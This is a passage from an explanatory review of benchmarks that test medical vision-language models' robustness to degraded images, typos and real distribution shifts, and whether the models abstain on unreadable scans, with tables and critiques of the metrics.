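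The main comparison uses sparse-view CT and a random mixture of the four typing errors. It tests one medical model, Lingshu-7B, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini and two open general-purpose models, InternVL-3-9B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA-Med is not included. The table shows accuracy on closed-ended questions and, for open-ended ones, ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

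| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, sparse-view CT | Accuracy, typing errors | ROUGE-1, original | ROUGE-1, sparse-view CT | ROUGE-1, typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 79.6 | 78.2 | 77.1 | 49.2 | 42.8 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7 | 65.7 | 66.8 | 34.8 | 29.1 | 28.8 |
| InternVL-3-9B | 75.7 | 64.3 | 59.3 | 37.7 | 24.9 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.9 | 60.7 | 66.8 | 45.0 | 31.9 | 39.4 |
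| Lingshu-7B | 78.6 | 77.1 | 69.3 | 75.1 | 59.8 | 63.4 |

GPT-5-mini and Lingshu each lost 1.4 percentage points of accuracy on sparse-view CT. Judging from the percentages, the test had 280 closed-ended questions, so each model had a net loss of four correct answers. Open-ended answers declined more, with GPT-5-mini losing 13% of its original ROUGE-1 score, Lingshu 20% and InternVL-3 34%.

The typing errors changed the ranking of the models. They lowered InternVL-3's accuracy by 16.4 points, more than the damaged CT images did, and Lingshu's by 9.3 points. One reason may be that a misspelling can split a familiar word into unfamiliar fragments, as in Xu and colleagues' example of "these" becoming "th" and "ese".

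In a separate test of Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE, an unrelated sentence lowered closed-ended accuracy by 17.0 points, while each type of typing error lowered it by 1.8 to 5.4. The gap was smaller on the OmniMedVQA questions, where an unrelated sentence lowered accuracy by 6.1 points and each type of typing error by about 5. This weakness may matter more in practice than misspellings, because clinicians often add background to a question. But the test used sentences about oceans, which is unrealistic because the background a clinician adds would usually concern the patient.

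### How the choice of fault changes the ranking

The paper's supplement covers the other six image faults. The table shows the percentage-point drop in closed-ended accuracy on SLAKE for five of them. The Qwen2.5-VL figures come from a smaller set of questions, and the InternVL-3 figures for sparse-view CT differ slightly from those in the main comparison.

| Fault | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o-mini | InternVL-3-9B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Lingshu-7B |
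|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-view CT | 1.4 | 5.0 | 10.7 | 13.6 | 1.4 |
| Low-dose CT | 0.4 | 2.9 | 7.1 | 7.6 | 2.9 |
| MRI banding | 7.4 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| MRI aliasing | 26.2 | 15.6 | 17.2 | 23.0 | 35.2 |
| X-ray movement | 2.1 | 5.7 | −0.7 | 8.3 | 0.0 |

GPT-5-mini was the most robust model on CT, but it lost the most on MRI banding and the second most on MRI aliasing. If Xu and colleagues had chosen aliasing for their main comparison, GPT-4o-mini would have appeared the most robust and Lingshu the least.

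Aliasing was the most damaging fault for every model, probably because it places one structure on top of another. It may also make some questions impossible to answer. The benchmark includes several severity levels, but the paper does not report separate scores for each level or any check by radiologists that the images were still readable.

### Why the two studies rank the models differently

The results of MedFM-Robust and RobustMed-Bench conflict less than they appear to. MedFM-Robust seems to show that medical models are more robust than general-purpose ones, while RobustMed-Bench's main comparison favours GPT-5-mini. But GPT-4o-mini, the only model in both studies, behaved similarly in each, losing about 6 points in MedFM-Robust and 5.0 on sparse-view CT in RobustMed-Bench. The apparent reversal depends on the other models tested, especially Gemini, whose score is doubtful.

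Lingshu's training data included SLAKE, the source of the questions in the table, which helps explain its ROUGE-1 score of 75.1 on the original images. A score that high can fall further when the images no longer resemble the training data. LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, by contrast, answered MedFM-Robust's questions without further training on them, and LLaVA-Med probably started from a low score.

The ranking can depend on how researchers calculate the performance loss. *MedQ-Deg* tested 40 models and reports these averages over its six task types. The relative drops are calculated from its published averages.

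| Group | Models | Accuracy on degraded images | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 9 | 49.2% | 3.2 | 6% |
| Open general-purpose | 21 | 31.6% | 2.9 | 8% |
| Medical | 10 | 35.6% | 2.8 | 7% |

The commercial models had the largest absolute drop and the smallest relative drop. By either measure, the groups differed little, and models within a group varied more. For example, Lingshu-7B lost 5.1 points, while the two sizes of MedGemma lost 1.9 and 2.4. Liu and colleagues' results therefore do not support a general claim that medical training makes a model more or less robust to poor images. The commercial models were still the most accurate group on the degraded images, which matters more to a user than which group lost the least.

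### Correcting faults without retraining

Xu and colleagues also propose a way to repair faulty input without changing a model's weights. They tested it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For images, the method works on the features that the vision encoder calculates, meaning the lists of numbers that describe the image at each of the encoder's layers:

1. **Collect examples.** The team ran 100 pairs of clean and degraded images through the encoder and saved the features from every layer. For each imaging method and fault, a clustering algorithm sorted the features into eight groups and calculated the centre of each.
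2. **Recognize the fault.** When a new image arrives, each layer finds the stored centre closest to the image's features. That centre belongs to a particular imaging method and fault, or to clean images, and counts as the layer's vote. The majority decides. If the image appears to be clean, the method leaves it alone.
3. **Shift the features back.** For the chosen fault, the method takes the example pairs in the nearest group and subtracts the degraded features from the clean ones. It finds the main direction of these differences, p, and moves the new image's features f a small step that way:

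f_corrected = f + 0.05 × p

The language model then answers the question from the corrected features. The method can only make the features more like those of the clean examples. It doesn't produce a cleaner picture, and it can't recover details that the fault has removed.

For text, the method uses several copies of the same model, each with different instructions. One copy looks for errors and rewrites the question, and another checks whether any errors remain. Ten such pairs work in parallel. Another copy compares the ten results with the image and picks the best, and a last one checks that it is a valid question. The process then runs a second time. This takes at least 44 model calls before answering begins, so the method avoids training but needs much more computation for each answer.

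The table shows closed-ended accuracy on SLAKE before and after the correction, in percent.

| Fault | Original | Degraded | Corrected | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI motion | 77.1 | 70.5 | 75.4 | 4.9 |
| MRI aliasing | 77.1 | 54.1 | 60.3 | 6.2 |
| MRI banding | 77.1 | 75.4 | 77.0 | 1.6 |
| Sparse-view CT | 73.5 | 59.9 | 63.1 | 3.3 |
| Low-dose CT | 73.5 | 65.9 | 67.9 | 2.0 |
| X-ray movement | 88.9 | 80.6 | 87.5 | 6.9 |
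| Missing letters | 75.1 | 70.6 | 73.3 | 2.7 |
| Added letters | 75.1 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 0.2 |
| Swapped letters | 75.1 | 69.7 | 69.9 | 0.2 |
| Replaced letters | 75.1 | 70.5 | 71.6 | 1.1 |
| Unrelated sentences | 75.1 | 58.1 | 70.9 | 12.7 |

The correction helped in every row, but some gains come from very few questions. The percentages for X-ray movement imply a set of 72 questions, so the 6.9-point gain is five more correct answers. On OmniMedVQA, the gains were 1.0 to 4.3 points for image faults and 3.8 to 5.5 points for text.

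The test also favours the method because it includes only the kinds of faults the method was set up to handle. The same simulations produced the example pairs and the test images, and the paper reports no test on an unfamiliar fault or a different hospital's scanner. The text-repair instructions list every kind of error in the benchmark and give the Pacific Ocean sentence as an example, so the large gain on unrelated sentences may shrink when the extra text is a plausible but irrelevant part of a patient's history.

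A poorly matched correction can also lower accuracy. With one group per fault instead of eight, the model's accuracy on low-dose CT was 61.4%, compared with 65.9% without correction. Xu and colleagues chose eight groups after comparing results on low-dose CT, one of the faults in the final test, so the result for that fault may be slightly inflated.

### Where the errors arise, and training against them

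Shifting the encoder's features can help only if the encoder contributes to the problem. *Beyond Accuracy*, an ICML 2026 paper, separates encoder failures from failures in fusion, the step where a model combines information from the image and the question. On SLAKE, PathVQA and VQA-RAD, changing the encoder alone altered the accuracy loss under perturbation by up to 25%.

Accuracy also tended to fall more when a perturbation made a larger change to the fused representation of image and question, with a rank correlation of 0.79. This suggests that correcting only the encoder, as Xu and colleagues do, could miss part of the problem. It does not prove that fusion caused the errors, since an encoder failure would also change the fused representation.

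Another approach is to build in robustness during a model's initial training. *Robust Pre-Training of Medical Vision-and-Language Models* (Filvantorkaman and Piri, 2026) presents Robust-MMR, a method that degrades medical images and their captions, hides parts of both and trains the model to fill in the hidden parts. The training also rewards the model for representing similar cases from different sources similarly, and for handling cases where either the image or the text is missing.

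When Filvantorkaman and Piri added noise to VQA-RAD's images and cut off part of the text, Robust-MMR scored 75.6%, compared with 71.0% for the best of three older methods. The paper's abstract compares it with 69.1% instead, which matches none of the three and makes the gain look larger. Robust-MMR's score fell 4.8 points from its original level, while the best older method's fell 7.2. Robust-MMR was trained on noise and shortened text, among other perturbations, so the test shows only that it learned to handle the kinds of faults it was trained on.

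## Whether models notice that an image is too poor to read

VLMs rarely report that a scan is too poor to read, whereas a radiologist can report the problem and ask for another scan. In a study from November 2025, VLMs flagged fewer than one in five severely distorted images on average. In a later experiment, MedGemma often kept answering as an image got worse, although how often depended on the order of the answer options. LLaVA-Med gave too few confident correct answers for that experiment to measure how its performance declined.

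### Weak and strong artefacts

Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, tested whether models could detect disease in brain MRI scans, chest X-rays and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans of the retina. They used 200 images of each type, half of them normal, and added five kinds of artefact, or image distortion: noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping and rotation.

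Each artefact came in a weak version that left the image readable and a strong version meant to make diagnosis impossible. With the strong version, the model should flag the poor image quality. The team tested GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2, MedGemma and BiomedCLIP, but not LLaVA-Med. BiomedCLIP is a medical model that only gives probabilities for preset labels.

The table shows the average results. The absolute drops are calculated from the first two rows.

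| | Brain MRI | Retinal OCT | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original images | 0.645 | 0.602 | 0.604 |
| Relative change with weak artefacts | −3.34% | −9.06% | −10.46% |
| Approximate absolute drop (points) | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Share of strong artefacts flagged | 0.194 | 0.128 | 0.115 |

Guessing would score 50% on these balanced sets, so the mild relative changes understate the decline. On chest X-rays, the models started only about 10 points above guessing and lost roughly 60% of that lead. On MRI, they lost about 15% of their lead over guessing.

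Some models lost much more accuracy than others. On chest X-rays with weak noise, BiomedCLIP's accuracy fell from 0.760 to 0.466, which is worse than guessing. Llama 3.2 classified most images as diseased and MedGemma classified most as normal, so both had poor accuracy before noise was added, and it could not fall much further.

Some artefacts raised accuracy on MRI. Weak cropping raised the accuracy of one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 13.3% in relative terms, to 0.739, perhaps because it removed the blank background around the brain. Uneven brightness raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 8.9%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that some models answered more questions when the images had weak artefacts. They counted every refusal as an error, so a model could gain accuracy by refusing less often.

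### Prompts and real retinal photographs

Detection rates were low on average but high in some cases. The older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 94.5% of MRI scans with strong noise and 82.5% of those with strong motion, while GPT-4o flagged 23.0% of the scans with strong motion. Claude flagged none of the strongly rotated scans, but that may not be a failure, because rotation preserves most of the evidence and a radiologist could turn the image round.

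The prompt also strongly affected detection rates. The newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 62.9% of MRI scans with strong noise when it could answer freely, but only 5.1% when the prompt allowed just a category such as "diseased" or "normal". A model that follows the second prompt cannot report a bad image, so a low detection rate there is weak evidence that it cannot recognize one.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped models flag poor images but did little to improve diagnosis. On chest X-rays with weak motion added, GPT-4o detected 80.9% of diseased cases with the restricted prompt and 33.1% with step-by-step reasoning, which made it refuse more often. MedGemma's reasoning contradicted its conclusion in 20.4% of answers for the original chest X-rays and 42.7% for those with weak motion added.

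Simulated artefacts may not resemble real ones, so Cheng and colleagues also used photographs of the retina from Chinese hospitals. They chose 100 good photographs, 100 poor but readable ones and 100 that eye doctors had labelled ungradable. The models had to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. GPT-4o was the most accurate on the good photographs, at 0.731.

MedGemma flagged 78% of the ungradable photographs, the highest rate of any model. It also had the largest relative drop in accuracy on the poor but readable ones, at 41%. These results may be connected, because "poor quality" counts as a wrong answer whenever the image is readable, so a model that flags too readily would do well on the first measure and badly on the second. MedGemma may also have lost accuracy by mistaking the artefacts for disease.

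### Confidence on degraded images in MedQ-Deg

MedQ-Deg defines a readable image more clearly, because its radiologists kept only images that still allowed a diagnosis, even at the severe level. It covers 40 models, but LLaVA-Med is not among them. The table averages the overall accuracy that Liu and colleagues report for each model.

| Group | Original | Mild | Severe | Drop from original to severe (points) |
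|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial (9) | 65.9% | 65.0% | 60.2% | 5.7 |
| Open general-purpose (21) | 58.6% | 57.3% | 52.8% | 5.8 |
| Medical (10) | 63.7% | 62.5% | 57.9% | 5.8 |

The groups differed little, as did the averages by type of task. About four fifths of the loss came between the mild and severe levels. A loss of about 6 points is too small to be the catastrophic collapse that Liu and colleagues describe, and three severity levels are too few to show where their "cliff effect" occurs. Small losses at the mild level are also to be expected, since the radiologists chose that level to preserve the diagnostic features.

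Faults specific to medical scanners and slides lowered accuracy the most, by an average of 5.4 points over both levels. Motion lowered it by 4.6 points, and changes in brightness and contrast by 2.0. The ranking of the models barely changed when they were tested on 2,000 questions about real degraded images.

To measure confidence, Liu and colleagues asked each question ten times, with settings that let the answer vary, and counted how often each option came up. If pᵢ is the share of answers that chose option i, and K is the number of options, then:

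H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

confidence = 1 − H / ln K

H is the entropy, which is zero when all ten answers agree and largest when they are spread evenly. The calibration shift is the average confidence minus the accuracy, and a positive value is supposed to indicate overconfidence. The shift was positive for all 40 models and grew as the images got worse. The paper calls this the "AI Dunning-Kruger Effect", after the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate it.

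However, subtracting accuracy from this confidence score can mislead, because the score does not estimate the chance of being right. If a model picks the correct option eight times out of ten on every four-option question, and the same wrong option the other two times, its accuracy is 80% but its confidence is only 64%, so it appears underconfident. A model that always answers "A" has a confidence of 100%, even if it ignores the image.

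The shift also grows partly because of arithmetic. If accuracy falls by 6 points and the answers stay equally consistent, the shift rises by 6 points. The result still shows that disagreement between repeated answers is a poor way to detect a degraded image. It doesn't show whether the models would have declined to answer, because the prompt required a single letter and the benchmark gave no credit for anything else.

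*Answer, Clarify, or Abstain*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that four medical VLMs gave confident wrong answers when images were corrupted, text was noisy or the image did not match the question. It proposes a separate reliability layer that decides whether the model should answer, ask for clarification or abstain.

### Following the same cases as the image gets worse

Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, gave models an explicit "I don't know" option and followed individual cases as the image deteriorated. They tested LLaVA-Med v1.5, MedGemma 1.5 and Ovis2.5, a small general-purpose model, on answering the yes-or-no questions in VQA-RAD, grading diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs (APTOS) and classifying skin lesions (HAM10000).

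The procedure had four steps:

1. **Measure certainty.** The researchers read the probability that the model gave each answer letter and calculated the entropy of those probabilities. They counted an answer as confident if the entropy was below 0.30. With two options, that means giving one of them a probability of at least about 91%.
2. **Select the cases.** Only cases that the model answered correctly and confidently on the original image went forward, up to 64 for each correct answer.
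3. **Degrade the image.** They added noise or blur in 13 increasing steps and finished with a completely black image as step 14.
4. **Find the breaking point.** This is the first step at which the share of confident correct answers is no higher than a model could score by giving the same answer every time. For VQA-RAD, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases, that share is 50%. It is 25% for APTOS and 18.5% for HAM10000.

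The main result is the mirage rate, which Hao and Floresca define as the share of cases at the breaking point in which the model still gives a definite answer, correct or not, instead of "I don't know".

### Why LLaVA-Med's decline could not be traced

LLaVA-Med almost never passed the second step. It was confident and correct on 24 of the 1,191 VQA-RAD questions (2.0%), and on none of the APTOS or HAM10000 images. MedGemma passed on 58.9% of VQA-RAD questions, 55.4% of APTOS images and 33.1% of HAM10000 images. Ovis never passed, mostly because it abstained or was unsure.

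LLaVA-Med's answers hardly varied, so a looser definition of confidence would not have helped. The researchers tested it on about 120 items from each dataset, with the options in their original order and then in reverse. In five of the six combinations of dataset and order, LLaVA-Med chose the same letter for every item. A looser threshold would have admitted cases in which that letter happened to be correct.

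A model that gives near-constant answers like these would also score almost the same on clean and perturbed images, which is one reason LLaVA-Med's small loss in MedFM-Robust is hard to interpret. A small loss is evidence of robustness only if the model's original answers depended on the image.

The result does not prove that LLaVA-Med can't read these images. Hao and Floresca acknowledge that their prompt format may not have suited it. On APTOS, its diagnosis changed with the way they obtained the answer. It chose "A", meaning no retinopathy, for every item when they used the probabilities of the answer letters, but it diagnosed mild retinopathy in 112 of 120 cases when it wrote its answer freely.

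### MedGemma at the breaking point

The remaining results concern MedGemma. All shares are percentages of the selected cases.

| Test set | Fault | Breaking point (step) | Still answering | Correct | Wrong | Wrong and confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | Noise | 8 | 84.4 | 67.2 | 17.2 | 6.2 |
| VQA-RAD | Blur | 7 | 86.7 | 67.2 | 19.5 | 8.6 |
| APTOS | Noise | 4 | 64.8 | 27.0 | 37.9 | 16.8 |
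| APTOS | Blur | 7 | 16.0 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| HAM10000 | Noise | 3 | 100.0 | 36.4 | 63.6 | 9.0 |
| HAM10000 | Blur | 5 | 100.0 | 35.0 | 65.0 | 17.1 |

The clearest evidence of a failure to abstain comes from HAM10000, where MedGemma diagnosed every skin lesion at the breaking point and got nearly two thirds of them wrong. On VQA-RAD, "mirage" is a misleading label, because most of the answers the model kept giving were still correct. The model had become less certain, which is appropriate when the image is worse.

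Most wrong answers at the breaking point were not confident, so entropy gave some warning of errors there. It became less useful as the images got worse. For HAM10000 images blurred to the breaking point or beyond, 78.5% of the wrong answers were confident. Given a black image, MedGemma diagnosed all 346 cases as actinic keratosis, a precancerous skin condition. A rule that rejected only uncertain answers could therefore miss many errors on the worst images.

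On VQA-RAD, MedGemma abstained on only 15 of 128 black images and still answered 63.3% correctly. In 37 cases it stayed correct at every level of noise, including the black image, and the correct answer was "no" in 34 of them. An ordinary benchmark would count those 37 cases as robust, even though the model could answer them without the image.

Hao and Floresca also measured how much the question text alone raised the probability of the correct answer. VQA-RAD questions with a larger increase were more likely to pass the initial selection, and MedGemma was more likely to keep answering them at the breaking point. Both associations were moderate.

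On APTOS, whether MedGemma abstained depended on where "I don't know" appeared in the list of options. MedGemma chose it for all 256 black images when it was last, but for none when it was at the beginning or in the middle. Reversing the order of the options also raised the share of blurred APTOS cases that still got an answer at the original breaking point from 16.0% to 83.2%.

The order of the options mattered even for undamaged images. After it was reversed, only 39.6% of the selected HAM10000 cases and 67.2% of the selected VQA-RAD cases were still both correct and confident. In many of the selected cases, then, MedGemma's confidence depended on the order of the options. Some of the measured decline comes from this sensitivity, and the mirage rates apply more to this particular prompt than to MedGemma in general.

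### Signs of abstention in the model's activations

Hao and Floresca also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from MedGemma's internal activations whether the model would answer or abstain at the breaking point. They could do this only for VQA-RAD and APTOS, because MedGemma never abstained at the breaking point on HAM10000.

The probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random case that got an answer above a random case that did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Just before the model began its answer, the probe scored between 0.895 and 0.994. Activations from the original, undamaged image also partly predicted what the model would do later, with scores between 0.713 and 0.825.

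Such a probe could in principle warn a user before an answer appears, but it would only predict MedGemma's behaviour. It was not trained to recognize whether an image is readable, so it would not flag a black image that the model was about to diagnose. The samples were also small, with only 17 VQA-RAD cases ending in abstention under blur. The APTOS results may partly reflect the position of the "I don't know" option.

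### False premises and hidden findings in MedVIGIL

It is hard to say exactly when noise or blur has removed the evidence from an image. *MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind RoMed, avoided this problem by covering the part of the image that contains the answer. It also included questions with false premises, such as ones about a finding that the image contradicts.

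The benchmark has 300 cases from VQA-RAD, SLAKE and two other sources. Two radiologists wrote the questions and marked the relevant region of each image, and a third made the final decisions. A fourth, who had no part in the design, took the test to provide a human reference. Every question has five options, and option E is always a safe response, such as correcting the premise or saying that the image is insufficient.

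The silent-failure rate is the share of false-premise questions for which a model chooses an answer other than E. The table gives results, in percent, for the radiologist and seven of the 16 models. In the last two columns, the image shows either only the relevant region or everything except that region.

| Reader | Original questions correct | Silent failures | Correct with only the region visible | Correct refusals with the region hidden |
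|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 95.3 | 5.8 | 91.0 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.7 | 22.0 | 64.6 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0 | 36.8 | 60.9 | 49.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.0 | 22.3 | 63.0 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4o | 59.3 | 53.0 | 40.6 | 37.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 55.3 | 31.5 | 40.1 | 12.0 |
| LLaVA-Med v1.5 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 35.9 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 31.7 | 51.7 | 12.0 | 39.1 |

LLaVA-Med rejected 57% of the false premises, more than GPT-4o did, but it recognized that a region of the image was hidden only 7.3% of the time, below the 20% expected from random guessing. This may be because a false premise and its correction both appear in the text, whereas a model has to look at the image to notice that a region is missing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shows the same pattern with higher accuracy.

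GPT-5.4-nano did better when the region was hidden than when it was visible, probably because it chose the safe option too often. That option earns credit only when the region is hidden.

The errors extended to time-critical conditions, where GPT-4o failed on 68.9% of false premises and Claude Opus 4.7 on 28.4%. The radiologist failed on 12.2%, though only 37 of the 300 cases are in this category.

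Jiang and colleagues combine the results into a single score, on which the radiologist gets 83.3 and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, gets 69.2. One of its three components is supposed to measure visual grounding. If V is the percentage correct with only the region visible and M is the percentage of correct refusals with it hidden, the formula is:

grounding = ½ × [(V − M + 50) + M] = ½ × (V + 50)

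M cancels out for every reader in the table, so noticing that the evidence is missing doesn't affect a model's combined score, and even a perfect reader would get only 75 for grounding. The separate columns are more informative than the combined score.

The team also blurred the original images in stages and finally removed them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 65.9% to 9.1% without an image. Because the answer key still expected a diagnosis, a score so far below the 20% expected from guessing suggests that the model mostly chose the safe option. HuatuoGPT-Vision scored 20.6% without an image, about what guessing would give. So some models seem to respond when the whole image is missing, even if they often overlook a hidden region.

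### Basic input checks in MedObvious

A sharp image can still be unsuitable, for example because it shows the wrong body part or is upside down. *MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice such errors before attempting a diagnosis. Each of its 1,880 tasks shows a grid of four or nine images. The model has to find the one that doesn't belong, such as an abdominal scan among chest scans, or recognize that all of them match, as they do in 37.5% of the tasks.

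LLaVA-Med averaged 28.0%, the lowest of the 17 models. The best model, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged 63.2%, and a human expert averaged 88.4%. The expert's scores in four of the five answer formats each match a whole number of correct answers out of 28, so the expert's average probably comes from a small sample.

False alarms were common. LLaVA-Med was right on only 17.5% of the grids with nothing wrong, and Qwen3-VL-8B on 2.9%, compared with 95.7% for the expert. Gemini-2.5-flash was right on 74.1% of the grids that contained an odd image, but on only 26.3% of the normal ones. A model like this would be poor at screening scans in a clinic because it would flag most of the valid ones.

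The answer format changed the results as much as the choice of model. When models had to locate the odd image, MedGemma 1.5 scored 86.1% with free-form answers and 23.6% with multiple choice, while LLaVA-Med scored 36.8% and 10.0%, respectively. On yes-or-no questions about a highlighted image, LLaVA-Med scored exactly 50.0%, which may again mean that it gave the same answer every time.

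## Real differences between patients, equipment and questions, the SURE-VQA study

*SURE-VQA* tests fine-tuned VLMs on real differences between patients, scans and questions. Kahl, Erkan and colleagues published the final version in July 2025. When they fine-tuned LLaVA-Med 1.5 on one part of SLAKE with LoRA and tested it on another, it kept only 48% of its accuracy on closed-ended questions. Some of that loss occurred because the two parts differ in difficulty. In a later benchmark of rare anatomy, which did not include LLaVA-Med, 25 other VLMs averaged 71% accuracy on typical images and 28% on unusual ones.

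### Three requirements for a robustness test

Kahl and colleagues argue that a robustness test should use real distribution shifts, because a model that performs well with added noise may still fail on a new type of scan. They also argue that the test should score the meaning of an answer instead of counting matching words, and include baselines that don't use the image.

Counting words fails on negations and synonyms. Suppose the reference answer is "there is a fracture in the left tibia" and the model writes "there is not a fracture in the left tibia". All eight reference words appear in the model's answer, so recall is 100%, although the meaning is reversed. The correct answer "broken left shinbone" shares only the word "left" with the reference, so its recall is 12.5%.

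The final version of the study therefore uses Google's Gemma as the grader. Gemma marks closed-ended answers right or wrong and gives open-ended answers 1 to 5 points. To check these scores, five people rated a sample of open-ended answers. Gemma's scores agreed with their ratings better than any word-matching measure did on two of the three datasets. On the third, where answers are lists of fixed labels, word matching did slightly better. Language models specialized in medicine were among the worst graders.

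### The seven splits

The study uses SLAKE, OVQA (an orthopaedic dataset) and MIMIC-CXR-VQA (questions about chest X-rays). For each split, Kahl and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one group of cases, then tested it on new cases from that group (unshifted) and on cases from a group they had left out (shifted).

| Dataset | Fine-tuned on | Shifted test | Unshifted test questions | Shifted test questions |
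|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | CT and MRI | X-rays | 689 | 1,779 |
| SLAKE | All questions except organ size | Organ size | 994 | 56 |
| OVQA | Hand, chest and head | Leg | 1,044 | 5,350 |
| OVQA | All questions except organ system | Organ system | 1,420 | 237 |
| MIMIC-CXR-VQA | Men | Women | 7,277 | 6,120 |
| MIMIC-CXR-VQA | White patients | Other ethnic groups | 8,101 | 3,713 |
| MIMIC-CXR-VQA | Patients over 60 | Patients under 40 | 6,686 | 2,076 |

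These shifts are real, but some are unlikely in practice. A hospital would rarely fine-tune a model on CT and MRI alone and then use it on X-rays. A more common problem is a move to a new hospital. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) explains that chest X-ray models can lose accuracy there because the equipment, patients and reporting habits differ. None of the seven splits holds out a hospital for testing. The shifts are also defined only by the fine-tuning data, although LLaVA-Med had already seen chest X-rays in its original training.

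### Relative robustness under each fine-tuning method

The study's main measure is relative robustness:

relative robustness = shifted score / unshifted score

A model that falls from 80% to 60% has a relative robustness of 75%, which is the same as a relative drop of 25%.

Kahl and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with three lighter methods on LLaVA-Med 1.5 and on LLaVA 1.6, a general-purpose model. The lighter methods were LoRA; prompt tuning, which places trainable vectors before the question; and (IA)³, which learns to strengthen or weaken parts of the model's internal activations. The table shows relative robustness on closed-ended questions, in percent.

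| Shift | Model | No fine-tuning | Full | Prompt tuning | LoRA | (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE, X-rays | LLaVA-Med | 51 | 84 | 73 | 51 | 75 |
| SLAKE, X-rays | LLaVA | 134 | 91 | 72 | 77 | 66 |
| SLAKE, organ size | LLaVA-Med | 130 | 63 | 57 | 45 | 61 |
| SLAKE, organ size | LLaVA | 66 | 64 | 78 | 80 | 65 |
| OVQA, leg | LLaVA-Med | 99 | 80 | 87 | 90 | 90 |
| OVQA, leg | LLaVA | 109 | 91 | 87 | 90 | 90 |
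| OVQA, organ system | LLaVA-Med | 93 | 10 | 105 | about 87 | 90 |
| OVQA, organ system | LLaVA | 174 | 10 | 69 | 39 | 93 |

LoRA was the most accurate of the lighter methods on unshifted questions, but on SLAKE it made LLaVA-Med the least robust. With LoRA, the model's accuracy fell from 88% on CT and MRI to 45% on X-rays. Its relative robustness averaged 48% over the two SLAKE splits, compared with 65% for prompt tuning and 68% for (IA)³.

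This is weak evidence that LoRA itself is fragile. With LLaVA as the base model, LoRA had the highest relative robustness of the lighter methods on both SLAKE splits, but the lowest on OVQA's organ-system questions. Cui and colleagues' conclusion that LoRA makes models more fragile than full fine-tuning does doesn't hold consistently here either.

Fine-tuning also doesn't explain all of LLaVA-Med's loss on X-rays. Without fine-tuning, its accuracy was 60% on the CT and MRI questions and 31% on the X-ray questions, the same relative loss as with LoRA. LLaVA's accuracy without fine-tuning rose from 56% on the CT and MRI questions to 75% on the X-ray questions. The two sets of questions therefore differ in difficulty or in their mix of correct answers, and relative robustness combines these differences with the effect of the shift.

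A low starting score can make relative robustness misleadingly high. Full fine-tuning kept 84% of LLaVA-Med's accuracy on X-rays, but that accuracy was only 57% to begin with. On OVQA's organ-system questions, the fully fine-tuned LLaVA-Med fell from 76% to 8%. These questions offer two options, so guessing would score 50%, and the much lower score suggests that the model kept choosing the wrong option or gave answers outside the two. This could be a single bad run, since Kahl and colleagues ran full fine-tuning only once per split, compared with three times for the lighter methods, but the same thing happened with LLaVA.

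The type of shift usually mattered more than the fine-tuning method. With the lighter methods, LLaVA-Med kept an average of 54% of its closed-ended accuracy on SLAKE's organ-size questions but 98% of its open-ended score. On OVQA's organ-system questions, it kept 94% of its closed-ended accuracy but only 63% of its open-ended score. Kahl and colleagues attribute this to how closely the new questions resemble ones in the fine-tuning data. For example, fine-tuning on "Is this a study of the [body region]?" can help the model answer a new question about whether organs are in that region.

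The open-ended percentages also overstate robustness, because the lowest possible score is 1, not 0. If a model's average fell from 4 to 1, with every answer wrong, its relative robustness would still be 25%.

### Real shifts compared with simulated faults

To compare real and simulated shifts, Kahl and colleagues added blur, noise and brightness changes to SLAKE's unshifted test images. They used LLaVA-Med fine-tuned with (IA)³. The table shows relative robustness in percent.

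| Change | X-ray split, closed-ended | X-ray split, open-ended | Organ-size split, closed-ended | Organ-size split, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild faults | 98 | 98 | 96 | 98 |
| Medium faults | 94 | 93 | 94 | 94 |
| Strong faults | 87 | 88 | 87 | 92 |
| Real shift | 75 | 79 | 61 | 97 |

In three of the four comparisons, the real shifts did more harm than even the strong faults. In the X-ray split, medium faults lowered closed-ended accuracy from 85% to 79%, while the change to X-rays lowered it from 85% to 64%.

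These results support testing on real shifts, but they don't show that real shifts are generally more harmful. They come from one model, one dataset and one fine-tuning method. The researchers also chose how strong to make the simulated faults, and heavier blur could have reversed the ranking. The simulated test kept the same questions, whereas the real shifts changed them. The organ-size result is based on fewer than 56 closed-ended questions, because the 56 questions in that test include open-ended ones.

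### Why scores above 100% on MIMIC show little

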